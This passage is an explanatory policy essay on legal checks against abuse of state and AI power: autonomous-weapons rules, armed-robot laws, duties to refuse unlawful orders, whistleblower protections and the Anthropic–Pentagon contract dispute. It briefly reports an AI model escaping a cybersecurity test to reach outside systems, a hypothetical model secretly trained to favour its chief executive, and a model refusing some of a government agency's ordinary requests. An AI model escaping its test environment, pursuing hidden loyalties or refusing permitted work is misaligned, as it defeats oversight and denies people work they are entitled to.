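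Robots would also remove practical limits that are not in the statutes. The government awarded a $292 million contract to house the troops in Washington, and governors can call many of them home. Soldiers must refuse a manifestly unlawful order, one so plainly illegal that obedience is no defence. A president with enough federally owned robots would not need to federalise anyone's Guard, so the argument that Illinois won would not help. The Posse Comitatus Act would still apply to military robots, but so would its exceptions. One of these, the Insurrection Act, lets a president use "such of the armed forces" as he considers necessary and does not restrict their equipment.

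### The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last revised in 2023, is the Pentagon's main policy on weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment.

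The directive is only agency policy, so the administration can rewrite it without Congress. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, told senators in May 2026 that it "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. The department had asked to raise the budget of its autonomous warfare group from $225 million to $55 billion. In June Trump ordered a new version of the directive within 90 days. The military's targeting doctrine had already changed in April. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the unpublished text describes future systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

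The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put the core of Directive 3000.09 into statute. Its draft of the 2027 defence bill repeats the phrase about human judgment and adds more specific duties, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Autonomous weapons would have to:

- let operators supervise them, intervene and shut them down;
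- include fail-safes that allow manual control;
- give operators enough data to monitor them;
- keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.

The draft would also ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, and create a register of failures and near misses. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat who contributed part of the text, wanted to guarantee "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) write in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* that the draft would stop the Pentagon from eliminating human involvement. That may overstate its effect, since a person who only watches and can press a stop button might satisfy the wording. The requirement to keep records could matter more, because investigators could use the records to work out why a machine fired. The Pentagon's testing office would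 check the weapons, but the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

The draft does less about use at home. The Arms Control Association found the draft's protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in rival Democratic bills. Anthropic's contract dispute with the Pentagon earlier in the year was also about domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

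None of this was law by early December. In July the House passed its version of the defence bill, which included a programme for reporting AI incidents, by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Eight days earlier, the Senate had failed to start debate on its version. Negotiators had still not published a final text of the year-end bill, which might also renew Section 702.

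Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo has now set deadlines for creating it.

### State and city laws on armed robots

States began to restrict armed police drones in 2013, when Oregon barred public bodies from flying them. Maine barred police from flying them in 2015. North Dakota banned only lethal weapons on police drones that year, which left police free to mount tear gas or stun guns.

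Ground robots got less attention until July 2016, when Dallas police used a bomb-disposal robot to carry explosives to a gunman who had killed five officers. The blast killed him. A person controlled the robot throughout. Police had bought it to make bombs safe, so a ban on purpose-built armed robots might not have prevented its use.

A 2021 California law requires elected local bodies to approve police policies on military equipment, so San Francisco had to decide in advance whether police could use robots to deliver deadly force. In November 2022 the city's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 to allow it as a last resort, then reversed itself a week later after public protests. The law worked because it forced a public vote before anyone used the equipment, but it did not determine the result, and a later board could still allow such use.

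Two years later, California's legislature unanimously passed a bill to restrict armed robots, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics*, Newsom thought the bill would block useful police work and limit officers' ability to use force with robots in some situations. Some cases do support his view. For example, a robot can approach an armed man in a barricaded house without risking an officer's life, and an officer who is not in danger has less reason to shoot.

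The Massachusetts bill, H.5444, would ban making, selling or using armed robots. It would also ban using any robot to threaten, harass or physically restrain people. Victims could sue, so enforcement would not depend on prosecutors alone. Police could still use robots for bomb disposal and in emergencies with an imminent threat. They would need a warrant where the Constitution requires one, and would have to report regularly on their use of robots. The House passed the bill 155 to 1. In July 2026 it was before the Senate's budget committee. The formal session was due to end on July 31, after which a bill can normally advance only if no member objects.

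Some manufacturers support the bill. Boston Dynamics, which makes a well-known four-legged robot, testified in favor of the Senate version in 2025. It and several competitors had promised in 2022 not to arm their robots, but a buyer can add a weapon later, and a company can drop its promise.

H.5444 also exempts the Massachusetts National Guard, federal defence work and defence contractors. Even without those exemptions, a state would find it hard to restrain federal agencies. The Los Angeles Times reports that the Ninth Circuit has barred California from enforcing a law that required federal immigration agents to display identification. California or Massachusetts would probably face the same objection if it tried to apply a state ban on armed robots to ICE.

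## Refusing unlawful orders and reporting abuses

The law gives some support to people who object when their superiors abuse power. Soldiers must refuse plainly criminal orders, and the law in theory protects officials and some company employees from being fired for reporting wrongdoing.

### When soldiers must refuse

American military law presumes that orders are lawful. A soldier who disobeys takes a risk, because a military judge will decide afterwards whether the order was lawful. In peacetime, wilfully disobeying an officer carries up to five years in prison. The presumption does not cover a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. The Pentagon's manual on the law of war says that troops "must refuse to comply with clearly illegal orders", as Goodlander, Crow and colleagues note in *Brief for Amici Curiae* (2026).

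The rule grew out of war-crimes trials. In 1918 a German submarine sank a British hospital ship, the Llandovery Castle, and then fired on the lifeboats. A German court convicted two of the submarine's officers in 1921. It rejected their defence that they had followed the captain's orders, because everyone knew that killing shipwrecked people was illegal. The Allies went further at Nuremberg in 1945, where obedience could reduce a defendant's punishment but could not excuse the crime.

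American courts kept the older test during the Vietnam War. Charles Keenan, a Marine private, shot a Vietnamese man on a corporal's orders. The highest military court ruled in his case in 1969 that obedience is no excuse if a person of "ordinary sense and understanding" would know the order was illegal. In 1973 it upheld Lieutenant William Calley's conviction for the My Lai massacre on similar grounds.

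This test works better for atrocities than for disputes about a president's powers. The Guard's orders in Chicago were not obviously criminal, so the defense of a soldier who refused them would have depended on how the Supreme Court later read a 1908 statute. Michael New, an Army medic, took a similar risk when he refused to wear United Nations insignia on a 1995 mission to Macedonia because he thought the deployment was illegal. A court-martial convicted him, he received a bad-conduct discharge, and the appeal courts declined to decide whether the deployment was lawful.

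Troops who are unsure whether an order is lawful can ask a military lawyer. In February 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying he did not want roadblocks to the president's orders.

### German soldiers and civilian officials

German soldiers must not obey an order that would make them commit a crime, and they may ignore one that violates human dignity or serves no official purpose. If they do obey a criminal order, they are guilty only if they knew it was criminal or the circumstances made that obvious, which is close to the American test. But German law gives more protection to those who refuse. In 2003 Major Florian Pfaff refused to work on a military software project because he feared it would support the invasion of Iraq, which he considered illegal. A military court demoted him, but in 2005 the Federal Administrative Court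 cleared him because the constitution protected his freedom of conscience, an argument that would probably have failed for an American officer.

Civilian officials in the United States cannot normally go to prison for disobeying a superior, but they can lose their jobs. Federal law forbids agencies from punishing an employee for refusing an order that would require the employee to break a law, rule or regulation. This protection is limited because an agency can dismiss the employee first and argue about the order's legality on appeal. It also may not cover someone who refuses a lawful task that serves an illegal project.

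Officials in policy-making jobs lack even this protection. In February 2026 the Trump administration issued a rule allowing the president to move an estimated 50,000 career staff into that category. The administration says agencies themselves will have to protect these staff from retaliation.

A German civil servant who doubts that an order is lawful must object to a superior, and then to the next superior up. If both confirm the order, the civil servant must carry it out and is no longer responsible for it, unless the order is recognisably criminal or violates human dignity. The procedure delays the order and records the objection, and civil servants do not have to risk dismissal by guessing whether the order is lawful.

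### Kelly v. Hegseth

A government can also discourage refusals by punishing people who remind troops of the rule. On November 18, 2025, Senator Mark Kelly and five other Democrats in Congress, all with military or intelligence backgrounds, posted a video telling service members and intelligence officers "you can refuse illegal orders" and "you must refuse illegal orders". They did not name specific orders. Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Pentagon action against Mark Kelly over illegal orders video* (2026) notes that Democrats were then questioning the legality of American strikes in the Caribbean on boats suspected of carrying drugs.

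President Trump called the video "SEDITIOUS BEHAVIOR, punishable by DEATH!" Prosecutors reportedly asked a Washington grand jury to indict all six lawmakers in February 2026, and it refused. Kelly was more exposed than the others because he is a retired Navy captain with a military pension. He sued after Hegseth formally censured him in January and began proceedings that could reduce his retired rank and pension.

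The two sides read the video differently. In a censure letter quoted by Cole (2026) in *Judge says Pete Hegseth is unlawfully retaliating against Sen. Mark Kelly*, Hegseth wrote that Kelly's conduct as a whole showed "specific intent to counsel servicemembers to refuse lawful orders". He argued that troops would understand which orders Kelly meant because Kelly had called particular operations illegal. Kelly's lawyers replied that he had only restated a settled principle of military law. Rizzo reports in *Judge halts Hegseth’s bid to punish Sen. Kelly for video message* that they also cited a 2016 speech in which Hegseth said the military would not follow unlawful orders from its commander-in-chief.

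The government's inference has some basis, since listeners interpret a speaker's words in light of what else he has said. But accepting it would let officials punish almost any retired officer who calls an operation illegal and also states the duty to refuse.

On February 12 Judge Richard Leon barred the Pentagon from punishing Kelly while the case continues. Leon accepted that the military can punish serving members for insubordinate speech, but found that no federal court had extended that power to retired members. When an appeals court heard the case on May 7, the government's lawyer conceded that Kelly never told anyone to disobey lawful orders and said that Hegseth had inferred that message, according to Law&Crime's *Astounded judges force DOJ lawyer to concede that Sen. Kelly never said*. Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight* (2026) reports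 that two of the three judges seemed likely to side with Kelly, while the third appeared sympathetic to the government. The injunction was still in force in mid-September, according to RadarOnline's *Pete Hegseth Blocked From Punishing Mark Kelly Over Military Speech* (2026), and no appeal ruling had been reported.

Leon's ruling protects a retired officer who states the rule, but it does not protect a serving soldier who acts on it. Threats may deter people from speaking even when they fail in court. Forty-one former military leaders told Leon that many veterans were already staying out of public debate for fear of reprisal, according to States United's *Kelly v. Hegseth*. States United represented them, so it is not a neutral source.

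### How a government whistleblower reports abuse

An official who can't stop an abuse by refusing may still be able to expose it. Suppose an analyst at the Department of Homeland Security discovers that her office is using face recognition to list people at peaceful protests. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects her if she reasonably believes that her information shows any of the following:

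- a breach of a law, rule or regulation;
- gross mismanagement, a gross waste of money or an abuse of authority;
- a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

A federal employee who reports abuse does not have to be right to be protected. She can even give the information to a reporter if it is not classified and no statute forbids its release. Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a reporter in 2003 about plans to remove marshals from some long flights despite a hijacking alert. His agency fired him in 2006, and the Supreme Court ruled in his favour in 2015.

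The analyst would more often start with the department's inspector general. She could also go to the Office of Special Counsel, a small agency that handles federal whistleblower cases. If it finds a substantial likelihood of wrongdoing, it can require the head of the department to investigate, and it sends the results to the president and Congress. Neither office can order the department to stop the surveillance.

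A congressional committee can apply more pressure because it can subpoena documents or hold public hearings. Federal employees have had a legal right to give information to Congress since 1912. The majority party usually decides whether a committee uses its powers, so a complaint about the president's officials is likely to go further when the other party controls the chamber, as Democrats will from January.

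If a department fires an employee who reported abuse, she can complain to the Office of Special Counsel. After 120 days without a remedy, she can take her own case to the Merit Systems Protection Board, a three-member tribunal for federal staff. She must show that her report contributed to the dismissal. The department must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. If it fails, the board can order the department to reinstate her with back pay and damages.

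Although these rules favour employees, whistleblowers won only three of the more than 200 cases that the main appeals court decided on the merits between 1994 and 2012. That record makes the odds look worse than they are for someone with good evidence, because agencies often settle the strongest claims before a ruling. Congress strengthened the law in 2012 and let other appeals courts hear such cases.

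The reviewing offices can also stop working. The board needs two members to decide appeals and did not have them from January 2017 to March 2022, by which time about 3,800 cases were waiting. It lost its quorum again in 2025 after Trump dismissed a member, and regained it that October. Trump also dismissed the special counsel, Hampton Dellinger, in February 2025 and gave the job temporarily to members of his cabinet. Because he has also replaced many inspectors general, the analyst might have to report the administration's misconduct to people the president can fire.

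### Reporting classified programmes

If the face recognition programme is classified, an analyst who tells a reporter about it risks prosecution under the Espionage Act, which does not allow the defence that a disclosure served the public interest. Thomas Drake, an NSA official, raised concerns inside the agency and with congressional staff about a surveillance programme before he talked to a journalist. Prosecutors charged him with ten felonies in 2010, then dropped them all a year later when he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour.

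The Whistleblower Protection Act does not cover staff of the CIA, the NSA and similar agencies. A 1998 law lets them take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The agency head then has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees.

An agency head can withhold a complaint from Congress. In 2019 a whistleblower complained that Trump had pressed Ukraine to investigate a political rival. An inspector general judged the complaint credible, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it on the Justice Department's advice. The congressional committees learned that it existed because the inspector general told them. Trump fired him the following year. A May 2025 complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, did not reach congressional leaders until February 2026. Gabbard's office called it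 baseless and denied obstructing it.

Intelligence staff who suffer retaliation can ask a panel of inspectors general to review their case, but they normally cannot go to court. An agency can also end a career by withdrawing a security clearance, and judges rarely question that decision.

### Whistleblowers in AI companies

Employees of AI companies may be the only people who know how a government customer uses a model, or what their employer trained it to do. Until recently they had little protection. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes an OpenAI researcher who risked nearly $2 million in shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

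| Law | Who it protects | What they can report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees, with wider rights for those who manage serious risks | Breaches of law and certain catastrophic risks |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Employees, and contractors in the 2026 version | Breaches of law and substantial, specific dangers |
| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and others | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act |

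Before SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, California already protected employees who reported suspected lawbreaking to the government or their managers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the new law expands what they can report by making it illegal for large AI developers to mislead the public about catastrophic risks or hide serious incidents. Employees responsible for managing such incidents are also protected when they report a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

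Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, update them monthly on the response to their reports, and brief the board every quarter. Whistleblowers can sue over retaliation, although National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that private parties cannot sue over the rest of the act. Once an employee shows a violation, the company must prove independent, legitimate reasons for its conduct, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*.

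It is less clear what a whistleblower who wins a lawsuit would get. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliation, which is trivial for a business with over $500 million in revenue. The Institute for Law & AI thinks damages in private suits could deter retaliation better than the fine. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* objects that the act does not provide for compensatory or punitive damages. Courts may have to decide whether whistleblowers can recover them.

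The act's coverage has two large gaps. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that a final amendment removed protections for contractors, board members and corporate officers, and that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry. The definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out cyberattacks and other crimes that a person directs a model to commit, as well as lawful federal activity. An engineer who found an official using a model to hack opponents could still report the crime. But the law might not protect an engineer who reported that a company had secretly trained a model to favour its chief executive's political interests.

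The closest thing to a test so far is a lawsuit by Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's xAI. Kim says the company fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to its leaders on safety. SB 53 had not yet taken effect, so he accuses the company of retaliation and wrongful discharge under California law. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) quotes his complaint, in which he argues that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" that it would commit unlawful acts. Under SB 53, an employee responsible for managing these risks might not need to show that the danger would lead to unlawful acts, if it were large enough. xAI did not immediately comment on the suit.

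Retaliation is also hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI says it fired her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies.

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed a nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, but Congress had not passed it by early December. The text would protect people who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, without SB 53's 50-casualty threshold. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of the OpenAI model that broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached Hugging Face's systems. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an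 employee who had foreseen this and warned the government.

The bill would also stop companies from forcing these disputes into private arbitration. Complaints would go first to the Labor Department, which handles similar claims from employees of listed companies under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. In the first three years after that act was passed in response to the Enron accounting scandal, the department ruled for the employee in under 4% of the cases it decided. Employees could take their AI cases to federal court if the department was too slow.

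The EU's directive is broader. It covers the public sector as well as companies, and protects colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation for a whistleblower's report. Organisations with at least 50 workers must normally set up an internal channel and respond within three months. Workers can also go straight to a regulator, and to the press if regulators fail to act or the danger is imminent. The AI Act applies these protections to people who report breaches of the Act, and the European Commission opened an online channel for them in November 2025. The directive does not override national rules on classified information, so it gives little protection to someone who works on a secret AI system for an intelligence agency.

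### When automation removes the witness

All of these protections depend on somebody who knows about the abuse and objects to it. Fewer people will be in that position if AI does their work. Project Maven's 20 staff now do what once took 2,000. If each person had a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting a given abuse, independently of the others, the chance that at least one person would report it would be about 86% with 2,000 people and about 2% with 20. Real colleagues influence each other, and each member of a small team may see more of the operation, so these figures are only an illustration. A leader can also choose 20 loyal people far more easily than 2,000.

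AI can weaken the duty to refuse even when a person remains in charge. A soldier ordered to shoot prisoners knows the order is illegal, but an operator who approves targets from an AI system may see only a location and a confidence score. If the system picked a civilian because of bad data, a person of ordinary sense might have no way to tell, so the operator would have no duty to refuse. Somebody may have made the unlawful choice months earlier, when designing the system.

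Engineers, testers and data specialists are therefore more likely than soldiers to notice some abuses. Many of them are contractors, whom SB 53 does not cover, and those on military projects may be allowed to discuss their work only with a few approved offices. Pfaff was in a similar position when he refused to work on the German army's software. He kept his rank only because a court accepted that an officer could refuse for reasons of conscience.

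## Contracts between governments and AI suppliers

A contract between a government and an AI supplier can restrain both parties. The government can demand tests, records and a right to inspect the system. The supplier can forbid particular uses or train its model to refuse them. An engineer who objects to a government AI project can rarely stop it alone, but the engineer's employer can write the objection into the contract. These terms require no new law, but the parties can also agree to drop any of them, usually without telling the public.

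### What the buyer can demand

US civilian agencies use and buy AI under two memoranda that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. One of them, M-25-21, sets rules for "high-impact" systems, whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before an agency uses such a system to help decide who gets disability benefits, for example, it must test the system and assess its likely effects. It must then monitor the system, keep trained staff in charge and give people a way to appeal. An agency that cannot do this is supposed to stop using the system.

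The second memorandum, M-25-22, covers purchasing. Since October 2025, agencies have had to include terms in new AI contracts that let them test and monitor what they buy and that make switching suppliers practical. A supplier may not train its commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's explicit consent.

These terms help outside overseers too, because an inspector general can't examine logs that the agency never had a right to see. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive the safeguards for a high-impact system, the budget office can rewrite both memoranda, and neither covers national security systems. A government can also use its buying power for political ends. In December 2025 the budget office told agencies to require "ideological neutrality" from the language models they buy. A supplier that wants to maintain one model for all its customers might change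 the model the public uses too.

The EU puts some of these duties into law instead of leaving them to contracts. Under the AI Act, suppliers of high-risk systems must keep technical documentation, build in logging and allow human oversight. These duties do not take effect until December 2027. Until then, public buyers can use voluntary model clauses, which a group supported by the European Commission revised in 2025.

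The EU's AI Act exempts exclusively military systems. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) concludes that a European lab that refused a military use would have only its contract to rely on, with no official designation to challenge. This is slightly too strong, because a 2009 EU directive on defence purchasing lets authorities exclude a bidder that is not reliable enough to rule out risks to national security. However, such an exclusion normally applies to one tender and does not stop other contractors from using the bidder's products.

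### How a seller can limit use

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), which draws on more than 400 pages of the paperwork obtained through a lawsuit, shows that the companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting".

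Anthropic supplied the Pentagon with Claude Gov, a version of its model for national security work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the terms in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), which uses the administration's new name for the Defense Department. Anthropic allowed many uses that it forbids to ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it prohibited two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

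Anthropic had no technical means to enforce those prohibitions. It could not change or shut down a model after delivering it, and it could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude Gov, so it would have learned of a breach only if somebody told it. Even then, companies that sue the federal government over a contract can usually win money but not a court order to stop the breach, and the people under surveillance are not parties to the contract.

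Training a model to refuse is more effective because it does not depend on anyone reporting a breach, but it is also less precise. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but a refusal during a military operation could be far more serious.

A supplier can also threaten to withdraw its model, but a presidential memo restricted this option in June 2026. Constantin reports that under the memo, suppliers need the government's prior approval to disable, degrade or modify a model that troops depend on. A supplier's best chance to set limits is therefore before it signs the contract.

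### The break between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two prohibitions. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. In March the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's civilian purchasing, proposed a similar clause for its AI contracts.

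Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The two sides also disagreed about a real operation. An Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor about Claude's use in a mission overseas. Media reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identified the mission as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use, but Emil Michael, the department's head of research, saw the executive's question as a sign that Anthropic wanted a say in operations. Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had suggested at a December meeting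 that the Pentagon call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the prohibitions.

On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree to all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused. More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

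Michael nevertheless kept negotiating. He emailed Amodei about new contract wording on March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### The two designations in court

A supply chain risk designation is a finding that a supplier endangers government systems, and it bars the supplier from some or all federal work. Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes, so the company had to challenge the designations in two courts.

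| | Section 3252 (defence law) | Section 4713 (2018 supply chain law) |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
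| Result | Struck down on August 27, 2026 | Upheld 2–1 on September 25, 2026 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin held that Section 3252 did not apply to a company that openly enforced its own terms. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond before acting.

Lin relied heavily on officials' conduct. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security days before he called it a threat. The government was still discussing how to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in sensitive work. Its lawyers had backed away from Michael's original claim that Anthropic could access a deployed model through a "backdoor", and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Their remaining argument was that Anthropic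 could not be trusted. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but not that it could impose penalties this broad.

By then the government had also narrowed its account of the first designation. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, its lawyers told the court that military contractors could still use Claude for other work, contrary to what Hegseth had announced.

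In April, the appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the second designation. According to MeriTalk, the court said Anthropic faced "a relatively contained risk of financial harm", whereas a suspension would mean judges interfering with military supply during a war. The court then upheld the designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a company "manipulates" a product when it trains the product to refuse tasks, even if its motives are good. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had reason to worry that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed.

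The majority also accepted that Hegseth had no milder option. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the judges let him make a "clean break" because reviewing Claude's uses one by one would have been slow and costly. They doubted that the designation had hurt Anthropic more than an ordinary termination would have, since the company's valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion since the designation. On free speech, they found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, as the Pentagon had kept doing business with the company through years of its public advocacy for AI safety.

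Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should take its meaning from the words around it, "sabotage" and "maliciously", and so should cover only subversive or deceptive acts. She warned, in a passage quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labeled a national security threat.

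The two rulings are compatible on the statutes, which are worded differently, but they are harder to reconcile on free speech. Lin was also reviewing Trump's order and Hegseth's announcement, which were harsher and more openly angry than the formal designation. Even so, the courts disagreed about why the government acted in the same dispute.

The D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate" is plausible as English but very broad. It could cover every leading AI developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. National Law Review adds that a software company could qualify just because it can cut off a customer who doesn't pay. The statute still requires the agency to find that a ban is necessary and that no milder measure would work, but these requirements do little to limit the agency if judges readily accept its findings.

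On October 13, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by either the same three judges or the full court. Anthropic argues that the panel turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) supports this view and contrasts the panel's use of a dictionary with what members of Congress said the law was for. The government opposed the request on November 18, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicts that the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court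 had announced no decision by early December.

A federal court ruling allows the Pentagon, for now, to keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. The ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using Claude, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) points out. But some contractors may stop using Claude entirely, because it is hard to tell whether an accounting tool that runs on it, for example, counts as part of a defence contract.

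### Should a vendor limit lawful military use?

Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. If an army depends on models from a few companies, and each can forbid operations that the law allows, those companies gain some of the unaccountable power that these safeguards exist to prevent. A commander also has to know in advance what a system will do. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief in support of the Pentagon, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that a supplier of critical systems should not keep control over lawful uses. The real-time telephone call that Michael described, if Anthropic did propose it, is a good example of such control. Katsas likewise wrote that the president and the defence secretary must balance the risks of the new technology, according to *Appeals court upholds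 Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The weakness of an "all lawful uses" clause is that existing law may permit uses no legislature has considered. Amodei's example, The Decoder reports, was the data-broker loophole, which could allow mass surveillance using commercial data. Pentagon policy, rather than law, sets most of the limits on autonomous weapons. The executive's own lawyers usually decide what is lawful, often in secret, so the clause lets the government buyer define its own limits.

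Selling with conditions also differs from interfering with an operation. The Pentagon knew about both prohibitions when it signed the 2025 contract, and it was free to buy elsewhere if the terms stopped suiting it. Thayer and Lin agree that a company may decline to sell and that the government may choose another supplier. They disagree about what the government may do to a company that refuses. Suppliers can bear the consequences of refusing if the government can only buy elsewhere, but if it can also order other companies to avoid the supplier, only a rich company with many other customers can take the risk.

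Harris and Cho note in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that public use of Claude surged after Anthropic's dispute with the government, even as some contractors grew cautious. A small firm that depended on defence work would probably have given in.

### The terms that rivals accepted

OpenAI agreed a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. An extract it later published allowed the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. That condition adds little, because the department writes the policy. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and the two sides strengthened the wording on surveillance. The revised text rules out the intentional surveillance of Americans, including through purchased personal data, and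 so covers Amodei's example.

According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI described its limits more broadly in July, saying its contracts exclude mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions.

OpenAI claims that its Pentagon agreement is safer than Anthropic's, partly because it runs the models in its own cloud with its own safety systems and so may be able to detect misuse that Anthropic could not see (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's*). Amodei dismissed the deal in a leaked memo as "80% safety theater". Outsiders can't judge which agreement is safer without the full contract and evidence of how the Pentagon has applied it. The documents released so far show that the Pentagon had asked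 OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates" (The Intercept, 2026).

According to DefenseScoop (2026), by May 2026 the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies, not including Anthropic, for AI on its classified networks. The announcement of these agreements referred to "lawful operational use". The Decoder presumes that the other companies accepted the same terms as OpenAI, but their contracts are not public.

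### How long vendor limits last

One supplier's refusal cannot prevent an abuse if another supplier is willing to help, whereas a single whistleblower can expose one. If each of eight companies had an 80% chance of refusing a demand, independently of the others, the chance that all eight would refuse would be about 17%. Companies also influence one another's decisions, since each has less reason to refuse once it expects a competitor to take the contract.

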